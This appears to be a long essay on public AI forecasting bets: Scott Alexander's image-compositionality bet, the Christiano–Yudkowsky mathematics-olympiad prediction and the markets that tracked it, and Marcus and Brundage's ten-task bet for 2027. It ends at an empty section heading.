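Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, before the bet began, but had not opened it to the public. Alexander asked around until a Google employee got permission to run the prompts. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so Alexander replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he also gave two passes to PARTI, another Google model, which got a third scene right in its eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed. He described the result as some evidence that scaling (training larger models on more data) was enough to improve compositionality.

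Alexander had not asked Vitor whether he agreed, and Vitor found out from hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over. They also disagree about the robot substitution. Alexander says in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that they agreed on it, while Vitor says that Alexander made the change on his own.

After readers protested, Edwin Chen of Surge had ten of the company's raters judge Imagen's pictures. Nine of them accepted the best cat. They split five to five on the best llama, because those who rejected it did not think the globe at the animal's rear was a bell, or could not tell whether it was attached to the llama or in the robot's hand. Nobody thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, and most of the balls looked more orange than red.

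Surge also showed people the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. None of the guesses Surge published mentioned a bell on a tail or a fox in lipstick. This was a good check, because Alexander knew what he was looking for and could read it into an ambiguous shape. When twenty raters compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's, they slightly preferred DALL-E 2 on the farmer, a prompt Alexander had counted as a win for Imagen. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

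Surge ran the test again in January 2024, this time with five raters for each image. Chen (2024) reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images out of ten and the farmer in two. The farmer images again failed mainly on the colour of the ball. DALL-E 3 got the other three scenes wrong every time, though two of the astronaut images came close. Chen showed these two to specialists who had not seen the prompt. In the first, they saw a fox in lipstick floating next to the astronaut. In the second, the astronaut was holding the fox, but they took the red patch at its mouth for a tongue or a cherry. Midjourney, another image generator, failed on all fifty of its images.

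The January ratings also settled a question in the annual prediction contest on Alexander's blog, whether any AI would win the bet by the end of 2023. Prediction-market users had put the chance at 62%, and some of them reacted to Chen's ruling with insults. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), a question with 85 forecasters, had a community estimate of 90%. One miss doesn't prove that the Metaculus forecasters were badly calibrated, but they scored nearly two bits worse than the market, because they had given a 10% chance to no AI winning and the market had given it 38%.

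Forecasters had to judge both how good the image generators would be and how strictly Chen's raters would read words like "holding" and "red". Someone could be right about the technology and still lose if the raters didn't count an orange ball as red.

Scoring Imagen 3 in late 2024 raised the same difficulty. One person ran the prompts with only four images for each and counted four passes. Alexander counted three in the December images he examined, because the raven picture did not look like stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. He tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no reply and let the bet run to its end.

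On 1 June 2025, a reader generated images with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, and all five scenes came out right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. He accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Surge's raters had judged earlier balls more strictly, but the other four scenes passed, so the ball could not have changed the result. Alexander came to think that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

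### Marcus's objection

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, had attacked the bet when Alexander first claimed victory. He compared Imagen to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was responding to its trainer's face and posture. He complained that Alexander had used only five prompts, allowed ten tries at each, run several models and celebrated the best one. Researchers already had a better test, Winoground, with 1,600 items. In it, a system must match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as plants around a lightbulb and a lightbulb around plants. Humans scored about 90%, and none of the models tested did much better than chance.

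The statistical part of this complaint is weaker than it looks. Marcus compared three passes out of five to penny flips, but a penny lands heads half the time, while a program that ignored how the words relate would seldom put lipstick on the right animal in the right arms. A few correct pictures show that a system can draw those scenes, but they are much weaker evidence about scenes nobody tried. Alexander conceded that Marcus had made sensible points about how confident to be after five examples.

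In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. He still denied that AI had mastered compositionality, which Alexander's opening sentence had implied. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years and so could have entered the training data, and that companies can produce extra examples to fix any known fault. He also argued that it is rarely possible to tell from a single output how a system produced it, since different mechanisms can give the same answer.

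He then wrote a new prompt for GPT-4o that described five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. The model got it wrong four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

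This supports his claim about mastery, since a system that had mastered the skill would not fail so easily. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o won through familiarity with the prompts. His stage scene was new, but it was also much harder than any of the five in the bet, so either its novelty or its difficulty could explain the failures. Testing new prompts about as hard as the old ones would separate the two explanations. Alexander said he had tried such prompts and that the models did about as well. One sceptical reader proposed a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, and found the result convincing. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

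Marcus's best-known example also counts against the idea that publicity is enough to get a prompt fixed. In 2022 he made "horse rides astronaut" famous as a prompt that image generators got wrong by drawing the astronaut on the horse. *Image generation* reports that when he tried it on Google's new Imagen 4 in June 2025, the model failed four times out of four.

One of Alexander's readers suggested that Gwern, or someone else independent, should also have written fresh prompts of similar complexity for the final test. This would have dealt with the problem and taken very little extra work.

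### Alexander's own counterexample

Alexander's victory post included a prompt of his own that GPT-4o did not get quite right. He had requested a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, and a raven on the fox's shoulder with a key in its mouth. In the picture, the raven sat almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. A careful human can follow a description of almost any length, so he considered whether people understand a scene in some way that the model does not.

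Alexander suggested that the model is like a person who hears a long description once and tries to remember all of it. He compared this with mental arithmetic, where the models of the time could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones, much like people. If that is right, the problem should disappear once a system can draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. He said he could not prove this, and noted that the model, unlike that person, has access to the whole prompt throughout.

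Some of his readers suggested instead that a system may fall back on the most common version of an object, so that basketballs come out orange and clocks show ten past ten, the usual time in advertisements. The two explanations predict different mistakes. If memory is the limit, short prompts should work and errors should increase with the number of details. A system that falls back on common versions should fail even on a short prompt whenever it requires something unusual.

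Many of the published failures involve short prompts. Marcus could not get Imagen 4 to draw a watch at twenty past three, and image generators have also failed to draw bicycles without wheels. So limited memory can't be the whole explanation, though the misplaced raven looks more like a failure to fit everything in than a habit.

### What the two bettors got right

Alexander was right that ordinary progress would solve these prompts within three years. His first guess of a few months was much too early, because even by his own scoring the first legitimate pass came about two and a half years later, in late 2024. Vitor wrote after the result that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", and that he would have won a two-year bet. Surge's ratings from January 2024 make that plausible.

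The bet did not settle why the problem went away. Alexander had argued that scale would be enough, but GPT-4o differs from DALL-E 2 in more than size. DALL-E 2 refines random noise into a picture, while observers believe that GPT-4o builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. The terms did not mention method, so Alexander could win through a new design as well as through scale. Still, GPT-4o learned from large amounts of data like its predecessors, and nobody had to add the explicit world model that Vitor had thought necessary, so the result fits Alexander's view better than Vitor's.

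Each man kept his wider view. Alexander thinks understanding is just matching deeper patterns, and that the bet's result fits this well. Vitor still considers compositionality one of the main weaknesses of current systems, and he gave a new example from programming. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to add a small feature to a script. It returned a program half as long that did not run, along with a neat explanation of every change.

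So Vitor partly revised his view of how fast the systems would improve, but not his view of what they lack. He and Alexander shared a criterion and had several early tests, but the prompts measured only part of Vitor's claim. A bet on whether a system could reliably draw many unfamiliar scenes would have tested his view more directly, and he would have found the result harder to dismiss.

### How fast lists of failures go out of date

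Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Marcus, has given the clearest measurement. Marcus and Davis had published a collection of ChatGPT's drawing failures in December 2024. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2025) reports what happened when Davis repeated 17 of the prompts in July 2025. He gave the system three chances at each and described the mistake after every wrong attempt. It had failed on eleven of the 17 in November 2024. In the new test, GPT-4o failed on only four of those eleven, and most of its wrong answers were closer than before. The prompts dated from September and October 2022 and had been public for nearly three years, so OpenAI may have trained on them.

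Most of the remaining failures involved how objects are built or work. An aeroplane with eagle's wings kept its ordinary wings, and a bicycle without wheels had a broken chain. One failure is debatable. Davis had asked for a coffee cup with many holes, and he marked the picture wrong because the coffee would have run out, which the prompt had not mentioned. GPT-4o also failed a new test he added, a bicycle with both pedals visible and properly aligned.

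Some of Marcus's June 2025 examples were out of date almost as soon as he published them, because he had run them on Imagen 4 and other systems were better. He acknowledged that OpenAI's o3 did better on some of them. Within weeks, one of Alexander's readers tried altered versions of the examples in ChatGPT, which correctly drew a stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy but made many errors when asked for a left-handed woman whose watch showed 3:20.

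Image generators took longer to handle "horse rides astronaut." In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The astronaut's toes grip strangely, and one chosen picture doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Even so, the phrase Marcus had used against image generators for almost four years now worked within a longer, stranger prompt.

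New failures have still been easy to find. GPT-4o correctly drew Davis's four-eared rabbit in July 2025. Later that year Marcus, in *What scaling does and doesn't buy you*, changed the details of the prompt to avoid anything the system might have trained on, and Nano Banana, Google's new image model, got it wrong. Because the two systems come from different companies, the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed only the original wording.

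The blogger Will Keleher asks each new image model for a spider without its left front leg. *Nano Banana 2 Partially Passes the Seven-legged Spider Test* reports a clear improvement on earlier models, which had often added legs. In the later *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher got a spider missing the wrong leg. When he tried to correct it, he got a spider with five legs.

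Several examples from 2022 still defeated a leading system two or three years later but no longer did by 2025 or 2026, though critics could still write new ones that worked. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Marcus's five characters on a 2026 system, so it is unclear whether that prompt still causes failures. A list of failures is good evidence about the system its author tested, but it doesn't reliably predict what the next one will be unable to do. The effort needed to find a new failure is a better measure of progress, but critics rarely record it.

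Marcus's prediction about the end of 2027 depends on this measure, because he said that counterexamples would still be "easy to find". The prediction has no resolution criterion, but his account of July 2025 suggests one. Someone who has not seen the systems' earlier failures could spend an hour with the best image generator on the last day of 2027, and Marcus would be right if that person found, say, six mistakes that independent raters also recognised. Both sides would have to agree beforehand on how complicated the prompts could be, since a human illustrator would also make mistakes if the description were long enough.

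## The Christiano–Yudkowsky prediction on the mathematics olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky staked their credit as forecasters, but no money, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, put the chance below 8%. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is best known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, put it above 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. The olympiad was the only part of their much larger disagreement that they managed to turn into a checkable question.

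### Whether progress will be gradual or abrupt

In the autumn of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of online chats, which were later published. Both expected AI to surpass humans eventually and thought this dangerous, but they disagreed about what the years before that would look like.

Christiano expected AI to develop like most other technologies, citing early computers, aeroplanes, trains and solar panels. The first version of an invention is usually poor and has little effect. As the invention becomes valuable, more people and money go into improving it, and progress becomes steadier and easier to predict. He therefore expected AI systems to improve gradually at everything, including AI research, and would have been very surprised to see them go from far below human ability to far above it within a year.

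Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't, at a date nobody could have worked out from trends in earlier vehicles. He also doubted that the systems leading up to AGI would earn much. He said GPT-3 had few uses because it was "not quite right and not quite complete", like a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is almost worthless because it can't handle the rest. On this view, AI could have little effect on the economy until it no longer needed people to fill the gaps, and then a huge effect very quickly.

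They tested these pictures on the board game Go, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best program was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then worked it out more carefully. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on Elo, a scale for rating players. DeepMind's program stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it had made sixteen years of progress at the earlier rate in five years. After allowing for faster hardware and flaws in the ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of the trend.

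The discussion changed Christiano's estimate but not his view. He thinks large jumps are possible in neglected fields and rare in crowded ones, and very few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind. Yudkowsky suspected that someone looking back can always find a measure on which progress was smooth.

### The search for something to bet on

Christiano became frustrated because Yudkowsky kept saying that events surprise people who reason as Christiano does. He replied that anyone who believes this should be able to name a future event that would surprise him, and he offered to bet on nearly anything. Yudkowsky expected that they would give similar probabilities, because each man thought the present world fitted his own theory and would look up the same trends before naming a number. He suggested starting instead from their different pictures of the last years before AGI and working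 backwards.

This produced several events that Yudkowsky would count in Christiano's favour, including $10 trillion spent on training one model, salaries of $10 million or more a year for ordinary good programmers, and a doubling of the world economy within four years. But Christiano did not expect the first two either. For the third, he offered odds based on a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, and admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before then unless the world was ending.

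They also discussed a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that it would come before AI pushed world economic growth to 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought this was more likely, mainly because he doubted that the economy would grow that fast before AGI ended the world.

One candidate came much closer to the real disagreement. Christiano said he would be surprised, and more so each year, if a clever idea improved AI by more than quadrupling its computing power would. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had exceeded that in 2017. By his reading of the original paper, it was worth about a hundredfold increase in computing power for English-to-German translation and about a tenfold increase for English-to-French. Christiano did not expect more gains that large, but Yudkowsky did.

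No bet came of it because they had not agreed on a list of measures. Christiano predicted that any future jump would occur on a task nobody had been tracking. He would then say the task had little value, and Yudkowsky would say the trend had been drawn after the fact. An agreed list of tasks and an independent person to measure the computing power might have solved this, but arranging them would have taken a lot of work.

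### The olympiad question

The olympiad already had a scoring system. Contestants solve three problems a day for two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and roughly a tenth of contestants win gold. Christiano and Yudkowsky could also borrow rules from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing contest for machines.

Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would meet the challenge by 2025, and said he would have to look into it before saying how much more. He then noticed that the challenge required the developers to publish their system before the first day of the olympiad. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and stood by more than 16% for the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano first thought a gold medal was well over five years away. After looking up old problems and the scores needed for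 medals, he moved to 8% for gold and 4% for solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 in most years and problem 3 in a few specified cases.

The two figures differ because problems that are hard for people are not always hard for machines. Christiano thought that a program could solve most olympiad geometry problems and many inequalities by mechanical calculation, and that in some years solving four of the six problems would be enough for gold. The four olympiads from 2022 to 2025 gave machines four chances at a favourable set of problems. He was much more confident that they could not solve the hardest problems, especially unusual ones in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

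Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on a prediction about whether an AI would win gold. Christiano published it in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and gave Yudkowsky a few weeks to revise his probability. He pointed out that a higher figure would earn Yudkowsky more credit if an AI won gold. After emailing him, Christiano treated the prediction as exactly 16%.

Some readers of the post thought both numbers were too low. One said that most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and another gave 30%. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion. The two had looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could also make a surprising prediction, but found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

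### What a gold medal would and would not show

Christiano also stated in advance how the result would change his mind. After a gold medal, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. (Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.) His probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to very powerful AI, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take the gold medal as some evidence that he had been too sure of his picture of the future. Gold without the hardest problem would change his estimates less, in the same direction, and silver or bronze would not change them.

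He also said a gold medal would not favour one man's ideas about intelligence over the other's, because both were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, so a leap there was compatible with his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. He called the prediction mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

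These two lists are hard to reconcile, because it is odd for a gold medal that shows so little about whether progress is smooth to raise the chance of an abrupt takeoff by 20 points. Christiano's reason was that a win would suggest AI is limited more by how much effort people put in than by the slow growth of models. If so, other abilities might also appear suddenly once someone tried. That argument is much stronger if a small team wins with a clever specialised program than if the medal goes to a general model built with enormous amounts of money and computing power.

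### One bit, or an eighth of one

Christiano measured the stakes in bits. The credit that one forecaster gains over another is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. If an AI wins gold, the two probabilities are 16% and 8%. If it does not, they are 92% for Christiano and 84% for Yudkowsky:

- gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
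- no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit, to Christiano

Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so Christiano could gain little from a year without one. Bits add up over separate predictions, so he would have needed about eight such wins to make up for one loss.

The calculation also shows how little either man could expect to learn. By his own figures, Yudkowsky had a 16% chance of gaining one bit and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits, an expected gain of about a twentieth of a bit. Christiano's expected gain, by his figures, was slightly smaller. Christiano said that a larger set of bets would have been better.

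Bits can be converted into money. Suppose each man starts with $1,000 and they bet at a price of 12%, midway between their estimates, with Yudkowsky staking about $45 against Christiano's $333. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends with $1,333 and Christiano with $667, a ratio of two to one. If not, Christiano ends with about $1,045 and Yudkowsky with about $955, a ratio of about 1.1 to one.

Christiano at first concluded from these ratios that someone who had trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal, and Christiano 1.1 times as much if there was none. A reader objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much effort on the question, and proposed factors of 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano largely agreed, moved the passage to a footnote and wrote that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other".

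He gave two reasons. The doubling rule assumes that the new result is independent of everything else people know about the two forecasters, which it isn't. More importantly, the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but readers wanted to compare their theories of AI. He still endorsed the rule as a general way of keeping score.

How much credit a forecaster deserves also depends on whom they are compared with. Soon after Christiano's post, a market on Manifold stood at 58%, and one trader bet it down to 40%. A forecaster who had adopted that 40% would have finished about 1.3 bits ahead of Yudkowsky and 2.3 ahead of Christiano. But only months before, forecasters had been far more pessimistic. Their median date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 a year later, according to figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Google and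 OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

### The results of July 2025

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, which did not count in Yudkowsky's favour under Christiano's terms. Willison notes that people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language by hand, and that some solutions took up to three days.

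Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* listing the conditions under which he would concede. The AI had to exist before 15 July, solve enough problems completely to reach the gold threshold, and keep to four and a half hours a day. It could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language but had to choose one answer per problem. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the questions, or run a hundred attempts and report the best. They could mark their own system's work if their conclusion looked defensible to him.

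The same comment addressed a difference between their wordings that traders on Manifold had already pointed out. Christiano's prediction was about whether an AI built before an olympiad would win gold at it. Yudkowsky's was about whether the capability would exist by the end of 2025, which would allow a model finished in December to take July's exam. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% for that version, and that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such a result, they "weren't predicting the same event".

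The results made the difference irrelevant. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. According to the announcement, reproduced in the discussion thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Three former olympiad medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score. The model solved problems 1 to 5 and offered no solution to problem 6.

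Google DeepMind followed on 21 July with an advanced version of its Gemini model, which also scored 35 points. Willison (2025) points out in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it solved the same five problems. Google had given the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on olympiad questions. Olympiad coordinators marked its work, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score.

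The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about such announcements. He pointed out that a school team would do far better if its leader gave it several days, offered hints, submitted only the best of six attempts, or quietly withdrew when no attempt succeeded. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed beforehand. His concerns are a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's figure, but they matter less for the prediction, because Google's result was officially marked and Christiano's rules already covered time limits and repeated attempts. The rules did allow any number of companies to try separately, so unannounced failures would not have counted against Yudkowsky.

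### How much the medals showed

In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Greg Burnham argued that the medals revealed little about progress. He used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which ran from 5 to 50 for that year's problems. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 five of the six were rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000. The systems solved those five, which were of medium difficulty or easier, and failed on the sixth, which was harder than any problem an AI had ever solved.

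AI systems could already handle most of this. In May, an earlier version of Google's model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 in at least one of four attempts and earned partial marks on two others. The year before, AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. Burnham thought the experimental models' reliability was new, because they had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without gaps.

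Burnham's own forecast shows how an unusual exam can upset a prediction. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) tried to separate informative results from ones that would only attract attention. There, Burnham gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a truly creative solution. Two models then solved problem 3, but it was unusually easy for a problem 3, and more than 15% of the human contestants solved it. The outcome he had given a 5% chance therefore happened without much of the creativity he had been looking for.

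A reader of Christiano's post had warned of something similar in 2022. He had served on the jury of another hard contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, and said that in 2015 a program built for the purpose might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems, with no chance of solving problem 6, a combinatorics question. In 2025, the AI systems also scored 35 points and failed on problem 6, again a combinatorics question. But they were general language models, which Christiano had thought less likely than a specialised theorem prover to win gold.

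Mowshowitz took the result much more seriously than Burnham did because of how OpenAI achieved it. OpenAI's researchers said they had done very little work specific to the olympiad and had relied on general methods that should help in other fields. Marcus objected that nobody outside the company had seen direct evidence of this. He also noted that the score was only slightly better than DeepMind's in 2024.

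If OpenAI's account is right, the medal came from the sort of development Christiano describes. Large, well-funded companies trained general models with more and more computing power, and scores rose from 28 points to 35 in a year. The medal is therefore weaker evidence for a hard takeoff than his 2022 statement implied. It is better evidence that powerful AI will come sooner than he expected, since he wrote before the contest that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

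### What the two men made of it

Christiano confirmed that an AI had met the terms, and Manifold's main market resolved Yes. He does not seem to have said publicly whether he then moved his probabilities to 40% and 50%. Yudkowsky does not seem to have published anything about what the result meant for the larger argument.

Mowshowitz called the outcome not entirely clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had concerned the hardest problem, problem 6, which no AI solved. He is right about Christiano's doubts, but Christiano had stated separate predictions for a gold medal and for the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky never gave a number for the latter. Under the published terms, Yudkowsky gets one bit for the gold medal and neither of them scores on problem 6.

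Christiano had already explained his low figure in the comment that set out his terms. He had made his extreme early estimates before looking at any problems, and he thought people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field (he had been at the olympiad in 2008). He then raised his estimate within a week without seeing any new AI result, so the correction was "not really about AI forecasting". He also suspected that a wish to stay consistent with his first answer had held his final figure down. This suggests that forecasters should look at examples of a task before they give a first number, which is a more useful lesson than the bit of credit.

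After the result was known, a commenter on the post wrote that he had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". He remembered that Christiano believed in both slow timelines and smooth progress, and that people tended to confuse the two. A gold medal in 2025 is relevant to the first belief but tells us very little about the second, which the 2021 debate was mostly about.

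The prediction had nearly everything a good bet needs. Both men had explained their reasoning at length, the terms were fairly precise, and the answer came within four years. But by Christiano's account, the question was not a crux for either of them, only the one point where they could name different numbers and expect an answer in time. Their disagreement over a fourfold gain from a single idea was much closer to a crux, and they dropped it because they had no way to measure the gain.

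### One event, several markets

Many people bet on the same event without sharing the two men's interest in it. Their markets had very similar titles but different rules.

| Market | What had to happen | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main question | An AI wins gold at an olympiad by the end of 2025 | Either Christiano or Yudkowsky, by acknowledging it | Yes |
| Manifold, public access | A model that outsiders could use before the 2025 olympiad wins gold at it | The market's creator | No, on 29 July 2025 |
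| Polymarket | An AI gets a gold medal by 31 December 2025 | The websites of two AI mathematics contests | Last trades priced No at 99.9 cents in the dollar |

The main question depended on the judgement of two named people, so it didn't need a rule for every case. Either man could say that a result satisfied the spirit of the prediction. But traders had to guess how the two would react. In early 2025 traders argued about whether a new model that solved the 2024 paper should count, until Christiano wrote that he would judge only on the 2025 olympiad. One trader complained that the terms favoured Yes because a single acknowledgement was enough. He imagined a company claiming in December that it had kept the July problems out of its model's training data, and one of the two men believing it.

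Manifold also offered this question as a sweepstakes market, with cash prizes. A trader who asked why that version had closed was told that its criteria were not good enough for a sweepstakes market. The same wording was evidently acceptable for play money. The copies of the question marked N/A appear to be the withdrawn sweepstakes version.

The public-access market was narrower. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) counted only models that people could already use when the problems came out, so that no information about the solutions could leak into them. This excluded both winning models, which only their companies' own staff could run. The market's creator relied on MathArena, which tests models on fresh contest problems and had found no public model close to gold.

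Some traders wanted him to wait because a new paper claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the six problems with careful prompting, and they expected similar papers to follow. The creator answered that the researchers had given the model hints and many attempts after the solutions were public. He joked that the perfect prompting strategy is to include the solution and ask the model to repeat it. He promised that if the same prompts also brought the same models to gold, or near it, on the 2026 problems, he would pay Yes bettors twice what they would have won. This was a fair test because prompts written with the 2025 answers in mind should not help much with new questions.

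Polymarket, where people trade with real money, offered a contract that would pay out if any AI got a gold medal by the end of the year. But the rule, as given in Struct's record of the trading, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, named as its sources the websites of the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a fund that rewards openly shared AI models. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published its model, so neither had won those contests. About 929 traders exchanged $1 million on the contract, and in the last recorded trades some were still paying a tenth of a cent for a Yes share.

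In July, someone who read only the first sentence might reasonably have bought Yes and lost nearly everything they bet. Polymarket's price would also have badly misled anyone who read it as the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard, since that had already happened. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*, a contract on a US exchange, had the same weakness. It named the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize, to verify the outcome.

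The differences affected prices well before the contest. On Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which accepted any reliably reported result within a month, a trader noticed that real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold stood at about 70%. Another suggested that the real-money contracts probably required an open-source AI. If so, most of the gap did not reflect different views of how good AI would be at mathematics. Suppose traders thought there was a 70% chance that some AI would reach gold, and a 43% chance that, if one did, it would also satisfy the contest's rules. The stricter contract would then be priced at 0.70 × 0.43, or about 30%, even if traders in both markets agreed about the technology.

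Even the most loosely worded version of the question was not forecast very well. The main Manifold market reached about 85% early in 2025 and fell to about 40% just before the results, then jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. Evidence about existing models may have caused part of the fall. In the spring, leading language models scored under 5% on the US national olympiad, where they had to write full proofs. The test was sound, but within four months the companies had better models, which traders relying on those scores could not see.

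Polymarket reused its wording after the result. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* lists a new contract with the same two sources, and in June 2026 a Yes share cost 82 cents. Either its traders expected one of the two contests to finally declare a winner, or they had read only the first sentence of the contract.

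## Bets on lists of tasks: Marcus against Brundage, and Barnett and Besiroglu's offer

Christiano said a larger set of bets would have been better than the single prediction he made with Yudkowsky. One way to widen a bet is to list tasks and agree how many AI must manage by a certain date. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have a bet of this kind that runs until the end of 2027. The AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered another in 2022, and both conceded within two years.

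### Ten tasks, eight needed

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. On 30 December, he and Marcus published a list of ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

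The two men sorted the tasks into four that ordinary adults might be expected to do, two that need an expert's ability, and four at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The table keeps the order of their list, which fits this grouping.

| Level | Task | What the judges have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about plot and motives | How many films, and what counts as knowing when to laugh |
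| Ordinary adult | Answer questions about new novels, going beyond the literal text | How few mistakes "reliably" allows |
| Ordinary adult | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything | Whether they match those in the *New York Times* |
| Ordinary adult | Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Which games to use |
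| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Who has to find them persuasive |
| Expert | Write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines from a plain description | How to show that there are no bugs |
| Exceptional | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Whether a book is that good |
| Exceptional | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, with little or no human help | Whether a script is that good |
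| Exceptional | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human help | Whether a field has really changed |
| Exceptional | Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | How much background reading a proof may require |

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because advances in hardware are hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Using ten completely separate systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed. They agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. One label is slightly off, since few ordinary adults could write an obituary for the *New York Times*.

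Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of the ten require work good enough for a major prize. The other seven would leave him one short, so he cannot win unless the judges accept an AI's book, screenplay or scientific discovery as being at that level.

### What the odds reveal

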